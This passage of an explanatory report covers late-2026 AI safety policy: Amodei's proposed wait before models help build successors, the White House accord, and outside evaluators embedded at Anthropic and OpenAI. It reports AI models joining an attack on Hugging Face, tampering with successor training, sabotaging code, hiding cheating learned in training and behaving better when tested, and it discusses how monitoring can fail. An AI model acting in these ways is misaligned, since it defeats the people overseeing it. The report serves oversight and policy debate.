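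That outline has five parts. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they started training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Outsiders would test models, and evaluators would work inside companies. A waiting period would limit how quickly a model could help build its successor. The government would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

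The last part resembles Anthropic's pledge to pause, which the company dropped in February partly because its competitors were not slowing down. A law binding all American developers would remove most of that difficulty.

### How a waiting period would work

Amodei wanted to prevent what he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without people understanding or intervening. It is hard to decide which uses of AI to ban. Companies have used AI for years to filter training data and make chips run more efficiently, and banning all of these uses would be impractical.

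He proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the abilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

If a company finished training a model on 1 January and faced a 90-day wait, its staff could test the model and use it for safety research, but they would have to use an older model to improve the next system until April. If the new model were deceptive or careless, they would have three months to notice before it could help design the next system.

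A regulator would have to settle several awkward points. Research on making a model follow instructions may also make it more useful. A company might release a series of small improvements, none "significantly" better than the last. The wait applies to research, so it wouldn't by itself stop a company from selling the model. Customers could include rival developers, and the rule would have to cover them too.

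On 30 November Anthropic adopted a voluntary version, which it called an experiment, lasting 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier. The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports a delay from November to January.

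Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment work. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), and Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 earlier that month, so customers may not notice the pause for a while.

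### How much time each measure buys

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how much each measure would delay two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
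|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The group's only estimate for the six-week delay in pretraining was that dangerous abilities would arrive two or three days later. It thought this estimate was slightly too low.

These are medians from wide ranges, and Lifland stressed that they are very uncertain. For the longer wait, the group assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he called generous. The figures for the 14-day wait are based on it staying in force throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. If only Anthropic observes it, or if the experiment ends after one model, the effect on the world's progress will be smaller.

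The second milestone is delayed longer because the wait applies again each time a better model arrives. The pretraining delay happens only once, and Anthropic's researchers can keep working during it. They may start the run in January with better methods than they would have had in November, and so recover most of the lost time.

Amodei defended six weeks as "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, because Anthropic could lose customers and perhaps its lead by waiting six weeks and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. The delay could also help a great deal if the weights would otherwise have been easy to steal, but the group's estimates leave out that benefit because they measure time and not the quality of precautions.

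The mathematician Olle Häggström was much less impressed. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that he should have written 85 instead of 50. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks, or less if researchers make progress with older models while they wait.

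Lifland viewed the experiment more favourably because it would let a company practise before a government imposed a longer wait. Staff would learn which uses are hard to classify and whether anyone breaks the rule under pressure. That seems right, provided Anthropic publishes what it learns.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI. The two-page accord contains four commitments but originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed on some dates, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

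| Commitment | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them | Hire one by 31 December |
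| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January |

Unlike most earlier promises, the accord covers training as well as release, so it could have applied to the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. It also includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

Nobody announced a penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and thought the companies should police themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

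There may be a little more enforcement than that suggests. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates. The commission might act against a company that publicly claimed to have an independent auditor and had none, but probably not against one that hired a lenient auditor.

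The scope of the audits is also unclear. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls being audited, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai asked who would audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter accreditation, but the question is fair because each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and a critical report can lose the auditor business.

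None of the four commitments lets an outsider stop a release. An auditor can report that a company's controls don't work, and the board committee is supposed to make sure management fixes them, but the accord doesn't require the company to keep a model off the market in the meantime. OpenAI's safety committee already has more power than the accord gives the board committee.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Shared standards could help evaluators compare companies, and developing them is less likely to raise antitrust problems than agreeing to slow down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that developers were "moving together as one", language that competition lawyers usually discourage.

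Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and Duball described the accord as a stopgap in its absence. The accord could help safety advocates because the companies will soon have teams and auditors that a future law could build on. But politicians who don't want a law can cite the accord as a reason to wait.

### Too little, too convenient, or the wrong people deciding

The AI Futures Project considers Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but far too small. Lifland wrote that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly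 as they could without losing.

Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian governments to build powerful AI first, he expects enormous benefits in medicine and elsewhere, and he thinks companies can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. In his view, Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy of leading by example makes no sense. He agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubted that this would remain true of AI far more capable than people.

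The disagreement is mainly about how long it will take to learn to align such systems. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by the AI Futures Project's estimates, the wait he proposes would add two to five months. Either an agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably, or his fifth measure, blocking models whose safeguards lag behind, would have to provide most of the delay.

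Lifland's group doesn't think the fifth measure is the right tool at the moment and prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research and development. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than they can judge whether safety has kept up with ability. But a cap is cruder, because it restricts careful and careless companies equally.

David Sacks made a different objection, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Regulatory capture is when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, for instance because large companies have won rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Anthropic, now a very large company, raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei published the plan.

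Some of the evidence supports Sacks. Mandatory tests and embedded evaluators are easier to pay for with $81 billion, and the leaked bill would have replaced some state laws with weaker requirements. But the waiting period would apply to a company with a significantly better model, so the leader would usually lose the most while others caught up. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A proposal can benefit the company that makes it and still be good policy, which is a reason to examine each clause rather than the motives behind it.

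Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that Anthropic's earlier talk of a global slowdown was not "a genuine call to slow down" and that he thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The six-week delay is only weak evidence against this view, because Anthropic chose the length itself and outsiders don't know how ready the company was to start training in November.

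Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objects to companies setting the pace at all. The people who would lose their jobs, or whose hospital an AI system might attack, have no say in whether Anthropic waits 14 days or 90, and they can't hold the company to its promise if it changes its mind. Duball reports a related argument about the accord from Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who said that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers would reduce the harm to the public.

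Amodei would accept much of this objection. He wrote that society must have a say, and he wants Congress to turn his voluntary measures into law. Until Congress acts, he can either slow his own company or not, and it is hard to see how the public would be better off if he didn't. The objection is stronger against the accord, which Trump offered in place of a law, than against a company that slows down while asking for one.

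## Outside evaluators inside the laboratories, September to December 2026

Amodei's plan for slowing AI development began with letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, a step each company could take alone. A team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, started at Anthropic in October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in November. These evaluators see far more than earlier outside testers did, but the developers still choose them and can withhold much of what the evaluators find from the public.

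### Why evaluators wanted to arrive earlier

Outside testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. According to METR's *Updates*, METR argued in January 2025 against relying on such tests because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. In June 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The next month, Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

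Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. It gave three reasons to start testing sooner. A misaligned model might do its worst damage inside the company, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

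A tester with only a chat window and a week can do little about any of these. Someone with nearly the same access as an employee can compare versions of the model saved during training, read its written reasoning, look through the monitoring records and ask engineers what went wrong. If a model cheated early in training but not in the final tests, the training records might show whether it stopped cheating or only learned to hide it.

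Embedding evaluators could also help where a developer may be unable to prove a safety claim without revealing how it trains its models. Apollo Research suggests that an independent group could examine the sensitive material and report only its conclusion. If several developers let the group in, it could also apply what it learns at one to the others.

Developers have reason to worry about leaks, though. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed METR's systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached anything sensitive, but evaluators become more attractive targets as companies share more with them.

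### METR before it moved in

METR used to warn people not to overestimate its role. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it wrote that it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight. It had run informal tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. After testing GPT-4, the team said it would need to examine the final version and do its own retraining before it could reliably judge the model's dangers.

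In October 2025 METR did something closer to an audit, reviewing a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as hiding weaknesses in code. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report and another Anthropic team's internal review of it. It also sent the company written questions, interviewed key employees, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it.

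METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but disputed some of its reasoning. Anthropic thought Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its intentions during complex tasks. METR replied that the model might act on simple bad goals almost by instinct, without writing anything incriminating. An early draft of the review listed six significant issues and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. METR also found Anthropic's relatively small redactions reasonable.

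METR's review was useful, but METR was mostly checking an argument Anthropic had written, using evidence Anthropic had supplied. Its methods at the time would not have been reliable if a developer had tried to game the review.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

After company leaders endorsed embedded evaluators in September 2026, the details became contentious. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depended on their findings. They also wanted each company to admit several evaluator groups and let them disagree in public and disclose the terms of their access.

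Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that the six can use nearly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

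The lack of a veto was new. Five days later METR published a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had agreed to do under older terms. The review disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked the whole review, although it redacted nothing.

OpenAI divided the work among four assessors, which it named on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

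- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It has also provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
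- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

The table compares the main terms. The OpenAI terms come mostly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and from the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

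| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The risks of building Anthropic's models | A specific set of questions for each assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing access, which began in October | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, from early December |
| Systems seen | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Selected models, training records, tests and monitoring data |
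| Funding | METR took no payment for its November assessment but got free use of models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Choice of staff | METR's team of six | OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can explain how this affects their conclusions |
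| Power to delay a release | None known | None known, but Transluce reports to a committee that has it |

Evaluators wanted to work inside the laboratories because models can be dangerous before release. Transluce can tell the public only about models that OpenAI has already released, which defeats part of that purpose. Its complete findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, so a warning about an unreleased model could still have an effect. But people outside OpenAI might never hear of it.

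Apollo and Transluce can at least describe the limits of their work. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, though it may remove the evidence behind the finding.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Altman pledged on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance.

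OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

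A small pilot is a sensible way to start, but Altman had promised something bigger in September. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they would study, but concluded that the terms didn't meet that pledge. He thought they might well satisfy the White House accord, which is less demanding. OpenAI mentioned the accord in its announcement, but not Altman's pledge.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

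METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best example so far of what inside access can produce. METR assessed how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's AI research, which bears directly on Amodei's worry about recursive self-improvement.

METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Most of this work came before the October arrangement, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The study is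 therefore not a full test of the new terms.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether an answer is right. The main evidence was an index that Anthropic uses to combine the results of many tests into one score.

| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
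|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth in Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic is working at twice its old speed, it would be working at about 1.2 times its old speed without the extra help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It was much less sure about the 80%, and thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

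AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is a fair summary, but it omits that the finding applies only to well-specified tasks. Research also involves choosing what to work on and interpreting ambiguous results, and AI systems that do better on tests may not speed up those parts as much.

In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

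### What readers can learn from a redacted report

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full access would not have settled the matter.

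Readers know the question, the methods, the range of estimates and which way the evidence pointed. They also know that METR stood by its conclusion after seeing more of the evidence than they can. But they can't check whether METR weighed the hidden evidence correctly, or whether another group would have reached a different answer. The 1.4 figure is a good reason for caution, because it suggests that the doubling depends partly on which models one includes.

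METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports that outsiders could not have seen. The public report, released in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. Anthropic's public statement was not false, since the company also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

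In September, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She explained that this lets outside scientists judge the evaluators too, and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Anthropic removed so much from METR's November assessment that it falls well short of this ideal. Cotra also preferred open-ended investigation to concentrating on verifying companies' safety claims, which she considered too vague to prove or disprove. Apollo, by contrast, has organised its work at OpenAI around four specific claims, such as that training did not reward subversion. Specific claims are easier to check, but an evaluator who checks only those could miss a danger that no claim covers.

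British legislators have tried to see the hidden evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the assessment on 27 November. On 4 December Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that the reasons for not publishing the report did not justify withholding it from a committee that could read it in private. His argument is a strong reply to the commercial objection, provided the committee can keep the report secret.

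The assessment is not known to have delayed a release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. It is unclear whether METR's findings contributed to the company's later decision to postpone training its next model.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

METR's interviews at Anthropic depended on employees being willing to talk. A dispute at OpenAI may have made such interviews harder there. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

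The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

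Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A company needs rules about confidential information, and contact with a respected evaluator doesn't excuse every breach. But if talking to METR was part of Korbak's job, OpenAI should have made the limits clear.

Whoever is right, employees who are unsure of the limits will probably say less. OpenAI's terms also require Apollo's team to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without prior approval, so an employee can't quietly raise a worry about management with Apollo. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This restriction protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip but does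 little to protect the employee.

Von Arx said that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator can request a document only after learning that it might exist, and evaluators often learn this from employees.

OpenAI and METR continued to cooperate formally. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI then included METR among its four assessors.

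### Can evaluators stay independent?

An evaluator who takes no money from a company may still depend on that company. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive the loss of any one company's help. But it couldn't do this kind of work unless companies let it in. Evaluators who want to return the next year have a reason to soften their criticism, and people who share an office for months may come to trust each other too much.

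Goodfire is in a more awkward position, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but OpenAI is still an unusual client because it might one day buy its assessor. OpenAI's rules for the programme cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

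METR's record at Anthropic is some evidence against the worry. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that an Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the company's employee survey for its small sample and question framing, among other faults. Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later. This shows that at least one developer will put up with public criticism, but not what would happen if an evaluator's finding threatened an important release.

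Amodei answers such doubts by comparing the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors see confidential information for years without publishing most of it, and banks continue to compete. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that close access must expose a company's secrets, but a weaker reply to the worry about independence, because bank supervisors work for a public authority. A bank can't choose its supervisors, redact their reports to the authority or end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. The authority can also order the bank to change what it is doing.

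Even those powers don't guarantee a firm response. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve found that its own supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly. Embedded evaluators at AI companies can't order fixes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions about development. OpenAI's safety committee could give Transluce's findings that weight, but it has not yet had to decide because the pilot runs into January 2027.
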